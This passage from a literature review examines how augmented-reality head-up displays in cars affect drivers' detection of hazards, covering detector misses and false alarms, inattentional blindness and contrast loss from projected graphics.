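Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared the two errors directly in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They analysed data from 140 people who searched still pictures of grassland for tanks and clicked on each one they found. In one group, every icon hovered over a real tank, but some tanks had no icon (imperfect recall). In the other, every tank had an icon, but so did some houses (imperfect precision). Recall and precision each ranged from 25% to 100% in six steps.

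Missing icons and false alarms both made people search less well, but false alarms did more harm. Errors also mattered more when they involved distant targets. Monfort and colleagues expected false alarms to be worse because a false icon draws the eye and takes effort to dismiss, whereas a missing icon leaves the person to search unaided. They cite a study by de Visser and Parasuraman (2011) in which people did better with a system that missed up to 70% of targets than with no system.

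This ranking may not hold on the road. Monfort's participants knew that the system's reliability would vary and had practised with a version that was right only a quarter of the time, so they had good reason to search the unmarked parts of the picture. They also had no time limit. A driver who has seen weeks of accurate boxes has much less reason to search, and perhaps only a second or two to do it.

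### Unmarked pedestrians in road videos

Two studies tested unmarked hazards using videos of driving scenes, so the participants did not steer. The larger one, *Inattentional Blindness in Augmented Reality Head-Up Display-Assisted Driving* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2022), divided 60 people into three groups, each of which watched a different type of video with AR graphics. Participants had to respond to any critical event, but the researchers recorded only their responses to pedestrians crossing the road. The AR-HUD made people less likely to miss pedestrians it marked and more likely to miss those it left unmarked.

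In this work, drivers with an AR-HUD were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road only when the pedestrians were unmarked. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites the finding without that qualification. Judging an overlay requires this distinction because the same display both helped and hindered drivers, and the detector's recall determines how often each happens.

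In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues showed 20 people videos with a high or low workload, in which no pedestrian had a mark. People missed more pedestrians under high workload. Wang and colleagues conclude that workload intensifies the overlay's effect, but this comparison cannot establish that because all the videos had AR graphics, and a busy scene would probably make people miss more pedestrians even without them.

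Chen, Song and Wang (2023), in *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving*, studied whether the position of an unmarked hazard matters. They reasoned that an AR-HUD may not recognise a sudden hazard in time, and that the hazard may then pass behind a graphic meant for something else. Thirty people watched a video and responded to speeding, red-light running, and unexpected pedestrians and motorcycles. The analysis covered only the pedestrians and motorcycles. The graphics were either in the centre of the view or towards the side, and the hazard either briefly overlapped a graphic or stayed clear of it.

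Neither graphic position was safer for all hazards. When the graphic was towards the side, people missed more of the hazards that overlapped it, and overlap also seemed to slow their responses. When it was in the centre, they missed more of the hazards that did not overlap it. A plausible explanation is that a graphic towards the side adds clutter where vision is already less sharp, while one in the centre holds so much attention that people notice less around it. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also could not show how many of these hazards people would have missed without an overlay, because all four conditions included AR graphics.

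### A ring around the wrong object

*Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues, 2021) provides the best measurements of what a misplaced mark does. One hundred licensed drivers, recruited online, watched dashboard-camera clips of real near-collisions and pressed a key as soon as they knew whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In some clips, a red ring appeared for a sixth of a second just as the hazard began to develop. Half of the rings surrounded the hazard, and the others surrounded a harmless object, such as another vehicle or a road sign, on the opposite side of the picture. In a separate set of clips, a red bar appeared along the bottom edge when the hazard began, without indicating where it was.

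| Graphic | Correct answers | Reaction time when correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 542 ms |
| Ring on the hazard | 88.2% | 479 ms |
| Ring on a harmless object | 76.1% | 600 ms |
| Bar at the bottom | 85.2% | 481 ms |

People responded 63 milliseconds faster with a correct ring than in clips without a graphic, but no more accurately. A misplaced ring almost doubled the share of wrong answers, from 12.9% to 23.9%. It may also have slowed correct answers by 58 milliseconds compared with no graphic, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. Responses were 121 milliseconds slower with a misplaced ring than with a correct one, and a car at 110 km/h travels 3.7 metres in that time.

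This result is especially relevant because a misplaced ring combined both detector errors, a false alarm on a harmless object and a real hazard left unmarked. Participants followed some of these rings even though half of all rings were wrong and the screen showed when they had answered incorrectly. A driver used to a better system might follow a misplaced mark more readily. But participants had at most a second of video after the hazard began, and a driver who gets an early mark at a distance has longer to recover.

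### A simulator experiment that found no harm

The main evidence on the other side comes from people driving in a simulator. Rusch, Schall and colleagues (2013), in *Directing driver attention with augmented reality cues*, tested 27 healthy drivers with an average age of 45. Each drove six sections of straight rural road, 54 miles (87 km) in total, in about an hour and a half. The simulator marked roadside pedestrians, vehicles and warning signs in every other section.

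The mark was a yellow diamond made of broken lines, which appeared when the driver was 350 metres from the object and closed around it as the car approached. It stayed in view for 11 to 13 seconds without covering its object. Of the three marked sections, one had no errors, another had 15% false alarms and no misses, and the third had 15% misses and no false alarms. The false alarms imitated an oversensitive sensor that reacts to debris blowing across the road.

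Drivers flashed their high beams as soon as they could tell whether a pedestrian was a man or a woman, whether a vehicle was a car or a truck, or whether a sign warned of pedestrians or deer. They also had to stay three to five seconds behind a car whose speed kept changing, which made it harder to watch the roadside. Two thirds of the events included a harmless object, such as a barrel or a phone booth, on the opposite side of the road. After each event, a recorded voice asked whether a particular object had been present, so the researchers could check whether the diamond had stopped drivers from noticing other things.

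The errors made no measurable difference to drivers' responses across the three marked sections, so Rusch and colleagues pooled those sections for the rest of the analysis. The diamonds also did not stop drivers from noticing unmarked objects. On average, drivers answered about 17 of 18 questions correctly with or without marks, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than half a question. Drivers who scored worse on a test of visual attention noticed less in general, but the marks did not disadvantage them further.

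Rusch and colleagues also report that a companion study led by Schall found the same overall pattern in older drivers, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one small group. The result also counters a common objection to the video experiments, because people who had to control a car and follow another one coped with an overlay that was wrong 15% of the time.

This result is limited, though, because it compares whole sections, in which the overlay marked most objects correctly. Each section had 18 objects to respond to, so a 15% error rate amounts to about three overlay errors per driver. If drivers had overlooked one in three of the unmarked objects, the average for that section would have fallen by only one object in 18. A smaller effect could easily have gone undetected in a sample of 27, and Rusch and colleagues say that the modest sample may have hidden some effects.

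The drivers also had to identify objects beside the road, and nothing stepped out in front of them. The objects were in plain view unless the driver was tailgating the car ahead. The researchers measured high-beam flashes, answers to questions and the distance to the car in front. They also recorded lane position and acceleration but found no major effects on either, which they attribute to the straight road. They did not measure whether a driver would brake in time for an unmarked pedestrian who walked into the lane.

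### Why the results may differ

Higher reliability probably explains part of why Rusch's results differed from those of Wolfe's experiment, where half of the rings were wrong. Rusch's paper cites an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that automation below about 70% reliability may be worse than none, and Rusch's system was always above that. But differences in reliability can't explain why Warden's participants followed false cues, because their cues were right on 83% of trials, almost the same rate as Rusch's.

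The timing of the false alarms may matter more. In Rusch's simulator, a false diamond appeared only when there was nothing else to respond to, so a driver who looked at it missed nothing. In Wolfe's clips, every misplaced ring appeared just as a real hazard developed on the other side. On real roads, a false mark can appear in either situation. It will mostly be a nuisance on an empty country road, but on a busy high street there is often something else the driver should be looking at.

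Drivers in the simulator also had little reason to be surprised. They were told to respond to every pedestrian, vehicle and warning sign, and a new object appeared about every 30 seconds, always directly beside the road. Because they knew another object would soon appear, they were unlikely to assume that an unmarked roadside was safe. Rusch and colleagues point out that frequent, expected targets keep drivers vigilant, and that a pedestrian hidden by a vehicle would have been a harder test.

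By Hults and colleagues' definition, an experiment tests inattentional blindness only if the object is entirely unexpected and unrelated to the participant's task. Once a person has noticed one such object, any later one is no longer unexpected. None of the road experiments is a pure test by this standard. Wang's and Chen's participants were told to respond to critical events, which in Chen's experiment included pedestrians and motorcycles. Their misses may be failures of divided attention, in which people overlook something they are partly looking for. This distinction affects how far the results generalise. If people miss unmarked pedestrians even when they are looking out for them, drivers on a quiet road, who see a real emergency perhaps once in several years, could well do worse.

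Workload may also make people using AR more likely to miss something unexpected. In a study by Dixon and colleagues, reviewed by Hults and colleagues, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a patient's head. With an ordinary display, 12 of 17 noticed at least one of two unexpected problems, a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve. With AR outlines of the anatomy, only one of 15 did. But when 73 surgeons only watched a video of an operation, in a study by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, AR made no substantial difference. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues suggest that operating the equipment had increased the workload in the earlier work. If so, experiments in which people only watch a road video may understate the risk to someone who is also steering.

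The effect of practice is harder to judge because Rusch's drivers spent only about 27 minutes in sections with marks, after a short training drive. That is long enough to learn what the diamonds mean but probably too short to form the habit of searching only where they appear. Reliance develops through repeated success, so a short experiment can miss it.

### Trust after errors

Few experiments have varied an overlay's reliability while somebody drives. The closest recent study, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), varied the reliability of sounds. Participants again watched dashboard-camera clips and looked for hazards, but the warning was three short beeps that did not indicate a direction.

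The first experiment had 46 participants and a hazard in every clip. In the warning block, beeps came between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after, but were missing from 20% of the clips. Beeps made people faster at every timing, by about 400 milliseconds for the earliest ones. When the beeps were missing, people did no worse than in a block without warnings. This is only limited reassurance about misses, because the participants knew that every clip contained a hazard and so could never take silence to mean that the road was clear.

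In the second experiment, Song and Wolfe removed that certainty by showing 48 new participants clips of which only half contained a hazard. The beeps gave the right information in 80% of clips for one group and 50% for the other, so even the more reliable system produced 20 false alarms among its 100 warnings. The beeps made no difference to how quickly or accurately either group detected hazards. People had apparently stopped using them, which would also explain why missing beeps did no harm.

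Drivers who distrust a warning system can therefore be better protected when it misses a hazard, but they lose the benefit of its correct warnings. Song and Wolfe cite a simulator study by Fu and colleagues (2019) in which drivers with an oversensitive collision warning coped better with a critical miss than drivers whose warning had worked perfectly, because they had learned to ignore it. In other simulator studies, including one on AR warnings by Schwarz and Fastenmeier (2017), drivers kept complying despite false alarms. Song and Wolfe note that these studies had at most eight false alarms per session, and suggest that people may tolerate a certain number before they give up on a system. If that number is about 20, an overlay that shows one false mark a minute would reach it in a 20-minute commute.

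Drivers are more forgiving of a needless alarm if they can see a plausible reason for it, and researchers call such an alarm unnecessary instead of false. A box around a man sitting outside a café is unnecessary, because he might have walked into the road, whereas a box around a postbox is false. Unlike a beep, an overlay shows the driver which object triggered it, so drivers may forgive many of its needless marks, but they may also find it harder to ignore. Wolfe and colleagues cite evidence that a flash away from the point of gaze attracts attention even when people try to ignore it, although Rusch and colleagues cite other work in which this happens only if the flash is relevant to what the person is doing.

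Drivers' stated trust in an overlay is a poor measure of how it affects them. In the tank experiment, the type of error and the distance of the target had large effects on performance but much smaller effects on participants' ratings of trust and workload. Monfort and colleagues suggest that people may not notice how much the errors change their performance. A driver could therefore be satisfied with an overlay that has made them worse at spotting unmarked hazards.

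Drivers are less likely to notice a miss than a false alarm. They can see every false alarm because the box has nothing in it, but they notice a miss only if they spot the hazard unaided and realise that it has no mark. If a driver also overlooks an unmarked pedestrian who waits at the kerb, nothing reveals the miss. Participants in the video experiments by Wolfe and Song were told after answering when they had been wrong, but drivers get no such feedback. Drivers could be especially likely to trust the overlay too much at night if car detectors, like the one tested on a mobile robot, miss more people in the dark while the marks they do show stay accurate.

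## Can a correct graphic stop a driver from noticing the road?

Even if the detector draws boxes only around real pedestrians and misses none who matter, the driver could still overlook something the display was never meant to mark, such as a brake light. People can look at a thing without attending to it, so keeping the driver's eyes on the road, the usual argument for HUDs, may not prevent this.

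If a graphic holds the driver's attention, the driver may not notice the light (inattentional blindness) or may respond to it late because the graphic drew their attention first (attention capture). Both can happen with a graphic that is accurate, well placed and useful.

### Watching two films at once

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard trace the effect to Ulric Neisser, who showed people two superimposed films in the 1970s. One showed a player trying to slap an opponent's hand, and the other showed three people passing a basketball. Viewers could easily follow either game while ignoring the other. In a later version, viewers pressed a key whenever one team passed the ball, and they often failed to notice a woman with an umbrella who walked through the game for about four seconds.

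Superimposed figures are transparent, which could make them harder to see than real people. In the late 1990s, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris therefore filmed the game with a single camera, so that everybody looked solid. A woman in a gorilla costume walked into the middle, faced the camera and beat her chest. She was on screen for nine seconds, but more than half of the people counting the white team's passes did not see her. Simons and Chabris also made transparent versions, in which the players passed through each other, and people missed the unexpected visitor more often in those.

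A HUD also lays one see-through picture over another. The comparison is imperfect because the road stays solid and keeps its full contrast wherever no graphic covers it.

How close the gorilla came to the players people were watching made little difference to whether they noticed it. Simons and Chabris took this to mean that people attend to objects and events more than to places. If so, moving a message from the dashboard to the windscreen brings the driver's eyes closer to the road but leaves their attention on the message. Pappas and colleagues later repeated the experiment with an eye tracker. Many people looked straight at the gorilla and missed it, while some who noticed it had never looked at it directly.

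Even without an overlay, drivers sometimes overlook what is in front of them. Accident researchers call this "looked but failed to see", and Brown's analysis of British accident data ranked it as the third most frequent type of accident. An overlay gives drivers one more thing to attend to.

### An aircraft on the runway

Pilots were the first to use HUDs, and the first warning came from research on them. In a NASA study, *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980), eight airline pilots landed a simulated Boeing 727 in poor visibility, sometimes with a HUD and sometimes with ordinary instruments. On one approach, a large jet taxied onto the runway. The pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it, and two of the eight never saw the jet when using the HUD. Yet the pilots flew more accurately with the HUD in every condition.

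These numbers are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Long (1994) points out in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention* that an experimenter had told two of the pilots about the jet, which left four usable trials with the HUD and two without. The two displays also differed in content. Late in the approach, the view outside was a better guide than the ordinary instruments, but the HUD was more accurate than the view outside, so pilots with the HUD had a good reason to keep watching it.

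Long designed a fairer comparison under Christopher Wickens, and the two later published it together. Thirty-two pilots each flew 36 simulated approaches with the same set of instruments, projected either over the runway or 13° lower, where an instrument panel would be. The optical distance was the same in both places, so the pilots never had to refocus. On the last approach, an airliner taxied onto the runway in plain view. Long left seven pilots out of the analysis because one had expected the airliner and six had seen it but waited in case it took off in time. The other 25 responded more slowly when the instruments were over the runway, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

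A possible reason is that pilots with a low panel know they cannot see outside while reading it, so they look up at regular intervals. Long cites Stokes and Wickens, who suggest that pilots may lose this habit with a HUD because their eyes already point outside. A driver reading from the windscreen could stop checking the road for the same reason.

Long also reports evidence against the effect. Richard Newman, whose company tested a HUD in a real aircraft, told Long that pilots flying with it noticed an obstruction on the runway sooner than the pilots beside them without one. The details are proprietary, and the two pilots had different jobs, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the HUD. Long reasonably warns that graphics may be harder to separate from the outside world in a simulator, where both are computer images and look alike, than a glowing symbol is from a real runway.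 The same concern applies to driving simulators.

Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that had shown equivalent information on head-up displays (HUDs) and head-down displays. HUDs helped with most tasks. During the final approach, they made pilots worse at detecting events, but only entirely unexpected ones. For a driver, this would mean that a HUD does harm only on the rare occasions when somebody steps out without warning.

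### Counting spots while watching for shapes

A driver may see a warning for only a moment while watching traffic, unlike a pilot on approach, who can spend minutes reading instruments. Sun, Wu and Spence (2015), in *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention*, studied this kind of brief overlap in the laboratory, with AR-HUDs in mind. Forty-five students saw black spots scattered over an area 36° wide for about an eighth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes, and reported how many there were. The three best counters won money, which gave the students a reason to put counting first.

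On the eighth trial, an outlined square appeared among the spots without warning. Of the students counting two spots, 47% reported the square, compared with 27% of those counting five and 7% of those counting eight, or one student in 15. Students then did 486 more trials, knowing that a square might appear. It appeared on about one trial in 13, and they noticed it 93% of the time. They missed about one square in 15 when there were up to four spots and one in ten when there were more. Expecting the square made far more difference than the number of spots.

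The square also lowered the students' counting accuracy from 76.4% to 72.3% and raised their average response time from 0.87 to 1.29 seconds. In a second experiment, 45 other students had to say whether the shape was a triangle, a square or a diamond. They identified the shape correctly 86% of the time, and their counting accuracy fell from 60% to 50%.

This bears on a dispute about how attention works. According to load theory, the main task uses as much attention as it needs and other things get what is left, so a driver who puts the road first would lose almost nothing to a warning. According to biased competition theory, everything in view competes for attention at once, and a conspicuous or expected object can draw it away from the main task. Sun and colleagues favour the second theory because the shape harmed the counting even though the students had every reason to put the counting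 first. They add that warnings appear mostly in demanding traffic, when drivers have the least attention to spare.

Counting spots is weak evidence about driving in traffic. The students had to remember the shape until the computer asked about it, which may explain some of the delay in counting. The shape also gave them no information about the spots, whereas a good warning shows a driver where to look on the road.

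A graphic can also do harm by appearing at the wrong moment. A sudden movement normally draws the eye, but people often overlook a change if something flashes just as it happens. Psychologists call this change blindness. Kitamura, Kinosada and Shinohara (2019), in *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality*, alternated a photograph with an altered copy and showed a translucent grey rectangle at each switch. People needed more alternations to find the change when both eyes saw the rectangle, and a brighter rectangle made the change harder to find. When only one eye saw the rectangle, they did about as well as with no rectangle.

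Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a child who runs into the road just as a notification pops up. The driver is already concentrating on the road and looking for danger, so telling drivers to pay attention would not solve the problem. A HUD image normally reaches both eyes. But a thin box around one pedestrian hides much less of the scene than a grey rectangle does, and nobody in this experiment was driving.

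### Text messages on a test road

The best evidence from a real car comes from de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, who tested 24 drivers aged 19 to 44 on a closed road in Virginia. The drivers followed another car at 56 km/h, about 150 metres behind it, in clear daylight with no other traffic. A HUD with a 15° field of view showed text messages of one, two or three lines at an apparent distance of three metres. The drivers read the messages aloud one after another at their own pace.

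While reading, the drivers also had to call out three things. One was the lead car's central brake light, which came on for about two seconds. The other two, a grey-clothed mannequin of a child 1.2 metres tall and a grey wooden target 18 centimetres across, stood just beyond the right shoulder of the road. Each driver met 24 such events, six of them with no text on the display, for a total of 576.

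The drivers missed 42 events and responded late to 18. A response was late if the brake light had already gone out or the front of the car had already passed the object, so in traffic it would often have been no better than a miss. Each row of the table covers 144 events, and the figures for "none" are the totals minus the other rows.

| Text on the display | Missed | Late | Share missed or late | Odds of detection without text, compared with this row |
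|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3.5% | – |
| One line | 9 | 5 | 9.7% | 3.0 times |
| Two lines | 14 | 5 | 13.2% | 4.5 times |
| Three lines | 15 | 7 | 15.3% | 5.4 times |

Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, which makes the change look larger in the last column than it does in the detection rates. Drivers detected 96.5% of events in time when there was no text and 84.7% when there were three lines, though failures became more than four times as common.

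The confidence intervals for the ratios are wide, from 1.1 to 8.8 for one line and from 2.0 to 15.0 for three lines. The experiment shows fairly clearly that reading text made drivers miss more, but not that three lines are worse than one, because the differences between message lengths could be due to chance. Three lines could plausibly be worse because they took 7.3 seconds to read, compared with 2.4 seconds for one line. A brake light that stays on for two seconds can turn on and off while the driver is reading one long message, whereas short messages give the driver more natural moments to look up.

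Text also seems to have delayed the answers that came in time. Drivers called out objects at an average distance of 46 metres without text and 35 metres with three lines. After adjusting for differences between drivers and objects, de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard estimated the difference at about 12 metres, or 0.8 seconds at that speed. They lost many measurements to static on the recordings and sun glare, so this result is based on 297 events.

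### What the drivers were looking at

Eye-tracking glasses showed where the drivers were looking in 55 of the 60 failures. In 33 of these, they looked at the object for at least a tenth of a second but never responded, which de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard count as inattentional blindness. In 17, they looked but responded late, which counts as attention capture. They failed to look at the object in only five.

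Drivers missed the brake light in 29 of the 33 cases of inattentional blindness and the small target in the other four. This surprised de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, who had expected drivers to miss more at the edge of their view. One of their explanations is that the text had nothing to do with the road and did not move with the car ahead. The test itself may also have contributed, since the brake light was on for two seconds, while the roadside objects stayed in view and grew larger as the car approached.

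Another important limitation is that the eye tracker recorded the direction of a driver's gaze but not its distance, so it could not distinguish looking at the text from looking through it at the car ahead. A brake light 30 centimetres wide spans only about a tenth of a degree at 150 metres. Some drivers counted as looking at the light were probably reading a word in front of it, with their eyes focused three metres away and the car slightly blurred. This weakens the claim that they looked at the light without noticing it. The practical lesson still holds, because their eyes were pointed at the road and they missed a car braking.

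No driver missed the child completely, and based on the published odds, only about two of the 192 responses to it were late. Drivers may prioritize whatever seems most important. But the child was also nearly seven times as tall as the wooden target, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of importance from that of size.

### How far the result reaches

The figures above come from drivers who were reading almost continuously, getting through nearly four one-line messages per event. A box around a pedestrian takes no reading and points at something on the road, so the figures are poor estimates of what such boxes would do. They are more relevant to the messages, song titles and notifications that the same display can show. In the simulator experiment by Rusch and colleagues, where the graphics did mark roadside objects, drivers noticed as many unmarked objects with the graphics as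 without them.

The study also compared text on a HUD with no text at all, not with messages on a phone or dashboard screen, so it cannot show that a HUD is worse than either. A HUD may well be better. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard argue that a HUD has its own danger, because drivers know they are looking away when they read a phone, but a HUD may lead them to believe they are watching the road as well. After the drive, only 8% said they had rarely felt aware of their surroundings, although 21 of the 24 drivers had missed an event or answered late at least once. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the average driver failed at two or three of the 24 events and could truthfully claim to have been aware most of the time.

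Real emergencies could produce more misses, because these drivers had practised and knew exactly what to look for. A review by Green found that drivers take about twice as long to detect a completely unexpected event as one they anticipate. Experience with HUDs, however, may reduce misses. Many of these drivers had probably never used one, and earlier research suggests that a HUD is less likely to capture experienced users' attention.

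The drivers stayed in their lane throughout the test. People can steer with peripheral vision while reading text with central vision, so a driver may hold the lane and still miss a brake light. A later section discusses whether standard distraction tests would catch this.

### Should the graphic sit in the middle of the windscreen?

If drivers miss things behind the text, moving the text to one side might help. In *Hit the Brakes!*, Smith, Jordan and colleagues (2020) tested how the position of AR graphics affected drivers when the car ahead braked unexpectedly. Drivers were more likely to hit that car when the display was in the middle of the windscreen. Long describes a similar result from a flight simulator, where people followed a path on the ground less accurately when the altitude readout was closest to the path.

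However, De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite evidence that graphics near the centre of view help drivers stay in their lane. This evidence includes *Evaluating Head-Up Displays across Windshield Locations*, a simulator study with 26 participants by Topliss, Pampel and colleagues. A designer who judged positions by steering alone could therefore choose the one that makes a rear-end collision more likely. Designers can't choose the position of a box around a pedestrian, because it has to appear where the pedestrian is.

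### Cues for people who are not steering

Another remedy is to add a cue that pulls attention back to the road. The main tests of this idea concern automated driving, in which the car steers and brakes and the person must be ready to take over. *Investigating the Effects of Augmented Reality Cues During Non-Driving Related Tasks* (Goodge, 2025) describes six experiments in which people did another task in augmented reality while monitoring the road. In the first, they popped virtual gems by looking at them while also responding to red circles. The game slowed their responses, and it made no difference whether the gems appeared in the centre or across the whole view.

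The University of Glasgow's *New research probes effectiveness of AR to improve self-driving car safety* (2024) describes further work by Goodge and colleagues. Participants sat at a steering wheel and watched 40 clips of real roads, each of which stopped just before a possible hazard. They then chose what would happen next from four options. Their second task was either collecting gems or copying a phone number on a keypad, using a tablet or an AR headset. They predicted hazards less well with either device than with no second task, so putting the task at eye level did not prevent the decline.

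Graphics that drew attention to the developing hazard improved participants' predictions more with the gem game than with the keypad, so a cue may help least when the person is busiest. In the thesis, Goodge also reports evidence of inattentional blindness with cues in a moving AR display, and concludes that time spent with eyes on the road is not an adequate measure of attention. In later experiments, cues worked better when they showed where the hazard was and were conspicuous enough to attract attention.

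None of these participants was driving manually. Someone who is steering has less attention to spare but a stronger reason to watch the road than someone collecting gems in a self-driving car. The results are better evidence for the point about gaze than for any estimate of how often a manual driver would miss a hazard.

### Does it help to attach the graphic to the road?

The strongest objection to this evidence is that most of the graphics had no connection to the road. People may be unable to attend to a text message and a brake light together because the two are separate objects. In *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993) tested a version of this idea, that people can attend to a HUD or to the world beyond it but not to both at once. A conformal graphic, such as a line that lies on the edge of the road and moves with it, might avoid this limit.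 Drivers may see the line and the edge as one object, in which case attending to the line would also mean attending to the road.

Long's experiment partly supports this. Half of the pilots had a conformal display, which laid an outline exactly over the real runway. Once the runway came into view, they flew more accurately with the display over the scene than below it, while pilots with non-conformal guidance did not benefit from the higher position. The delay in responding to the airliner was also clearer in the non-conformal group. But with only 25 pilots divided among four conditions, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

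De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite a review by Wickens and colleagues that reached the firmer conclusion that conformal graphics seem to make inattentional blindness less likely. The exception was a tunnel in the sky that some aircraft displays draw for the pilot to fly through, with which the blindness returned. The tunnel keeps its place in the world as the aircraft moves, but it has no real counterpart there, and its guidance is so compelling that it seems to hold the pilot's attention much as non-conformal symbols do.

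A car's display could show either kind of graphic. A highlighted lane edge has a real edge beneath it, but a glowing ribbon that shows the route, or a virtual car for the driver to follow, is closer to the tunnel. Poor registration can also undo the benefit. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard warn that if a graphic does not sit precisely on its object, the driver will see it as a separate image on the glass. They add that no commercial display yet places every graphic at the same optical distance as its object.

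A graphic that matched the scene perfectly would still direct attention only to the thing it marks. In Long's experiment, the airliner stood on the runway that the graphic outlined, so a pilot attending to the outline was already attending to the right place. A box around a woman at the kerb draws the driver's attention to her but doesn't help the driver notice a man stepping out across the street. This may be why conformal graphics made pilots worse at detecting unmarked events in the meta-analysis that Warden and colleagues cite. By the same reasoning, a driver following a highlighted lane should be quicker to notice somebody who walks into it than somebody still on the pavement.

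## When do the graphics themselves hide the road?

Augmented-reality graphics can make a driver overlook a pedestrian stepping into the road. A filled arrow can cover the pedestrian, or light from a pale graphic can wash out their coat until it no longer stands out from the road. Even graphics that don't cover the pedestrian can make them hard to pick out by surrounding them with too many lines and labels.

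On a HUD, covering and washing out are the same process at different strengths, because a projector cannot block light. A graphic covers the man only by adding so much light that he becomes too faint to see. The distinction still helps designers, because they can reduce covering by changing a graphic's shape and position, and washing out by changing its brightness.

### How added light lowers contrast

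People see an object because it is brighter or darker than its background. Luminance, measured in candelas per square metre, is the amount of light that a surface sends towards the eye. If an object has luminance *O* and its background has luminance *B*, its contrast is (*O* − *B*)/*B*. A graphic lying over both adds luminance *G* to each. The difference between them stays the same, but the background is brighter, so the contrast falls to (*O* − *B*)/(*B* + *G*).

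The table applies this to a hypothetical pedestrian who is twice as bright as the background. Luminances are in candelas per square metre.

| Scene | Background | Pedestrian | Added by graphic | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, no graphic | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Night, dim graphic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Night, brighter graphic | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Night, graphic at daytime setting | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
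| Day, graphic from the third row | 2,000 | 4,000 | 9 | 0.996 |
| Day, graphic at daytime setting | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.67 |

A graphic that adds 9 candelas per square metre removes nine tenths of the pedestrian's contrast at night and almost none by day. But the driver could not see such a dim graphic in daylight, so the display has to be far brighter then. If it stays that bright after dark, the graphic hides whatever is behind it.

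HUD engineers usually describe a graphic's brightness as a ratio, the luminance of the graphic and background together divided by that of the background alone. The graphic reduces the contrast of anything behind it by the same factor. Gish and Staplin (1995), in *Human Factors Aspects of Using Head Up Displays in Automobiles*, a review for the US road safety agency NHTSA, give the recommended ratio at night as 4, so even a display that follows this advice cuts the contrast of a pedestrian behind a graphic to a quarter.

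Making the graphic brighter than this may not make it easier to read. In an experiment that Gish and Staplin describe, symbols against a dim background were no easier to read at a contrast ratio of 8 than at 4, but the higher ratio would leave the road behind them with half the contrast it has at 4. In moderately bright surroundings, a ratio of 1.2 to 1.5 was enough, which leaves the road with at least two thirds of its contrast.

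Very bright surroundings cause the opposite problem by making the graphics hard to see. Gish and Staplin put the luminance of sunlit snow at about 34,000 candelas per square metre and the average maximum luminance of the car HUDs of their time at 2,842. Against snow, such a HUD reaches a contrast ratio of only 1.08, below the suggested minimum of 1.15. A correct box around a skier crossing the road might then be invisible to the driver, as if the detector had missed the skier.

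### Why dimming is difficult

Some HUDs adjust their brightness automatically, based on the light that falls on the dashboard. This can go wrong on an unevenly lit street, because a single brightness setting for the whole image cannot suit both the lit and the dark stretches. When the car passes under a lamp, the display brightens and may hide a pedestrian standing in the dark beyond it.

A display can also add light where it shows no graphics. Zhou and colleagues explain that the backlight in a liquid-crystal projector is always on, and some of its light leaks through the black parts of the picture. The driver sees a faintly glowing rectangle, which engineers call a "darkness window". If the black parts are a thousandth as bright as the white parts and the display is still at its daytime setting of 1,000 candelas per square metre, the leak adds 1 candela per square metre to the entire window.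 This halves the contrast of the pedestrian in the night example, even if no graphic is near them. Dimming the backlight separately in each area reduces the leak. Projectors that use tiny mirrors generally have darker blacks, but they cost more.

See-through headsets make the trade-off harder because they also darken the view. Erickson, Bruder and Welch, in *Adapting Michelson Contrast for use with Optical See-Through Displays*, found that Microsoft's HoloLens 2 lets through about 29% of outside light. If a headset with the same tint adds 3 candelas per square metre at night, the pedestrian's contrast falls to about 0.09, compared with 0.25 through clear glass. Erickson and colleagues treat darkening mainly as a way to make graphics legible in bright places, but note that it reduces contrast in the real scene.

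The formula describes physical contrast, but people do not perceive contrast in strict proportion to it. Kim, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Supra-threshold contrast perception in optical see-through augmented reality*, found that AR images in bright surroundings appear to have more contrast than the physical measurement suggests. If the same is true of real objects behind a graphic, a clearly visible car may lose less apparent contrast than the formula implies. But Kim and colleagues' explanation applies to patterns well above the limit of visibility. A man in a dark coat at night may already be close to that limit, so even a small loss could matter a great deal.

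### Reading letters through a display

Gish and Staplin report the results of a 1991 study by Okabayashi, Sakata and Hatada that measured how well people recognise things behind a HUD image. Participants had to identify the letter E, as in an eye test, behind a simulated HUD with randomly chosen dots lit.

| Dots lit | HUD contrast ratio | Letters recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| Half | 1.3 | 70% |
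| Half | 3.0 | 10% |
| Half, moving relative to the letter | 3.0 | 50% |

A ratio of 3.0 is below the night-time recommendation of 4, so the steep fall in recognition gives reason to doubt that recommendation for graphics that fill much of their area. Movement helped because participants kept their eyes on the letter, which blurred the moving dots. It helps drivers in a similar way when a screen-fixed graphic slides across the scene in a bend. A conformal graphic is designed to move with its object, so its movement doesn't make the object it covers easier to see.

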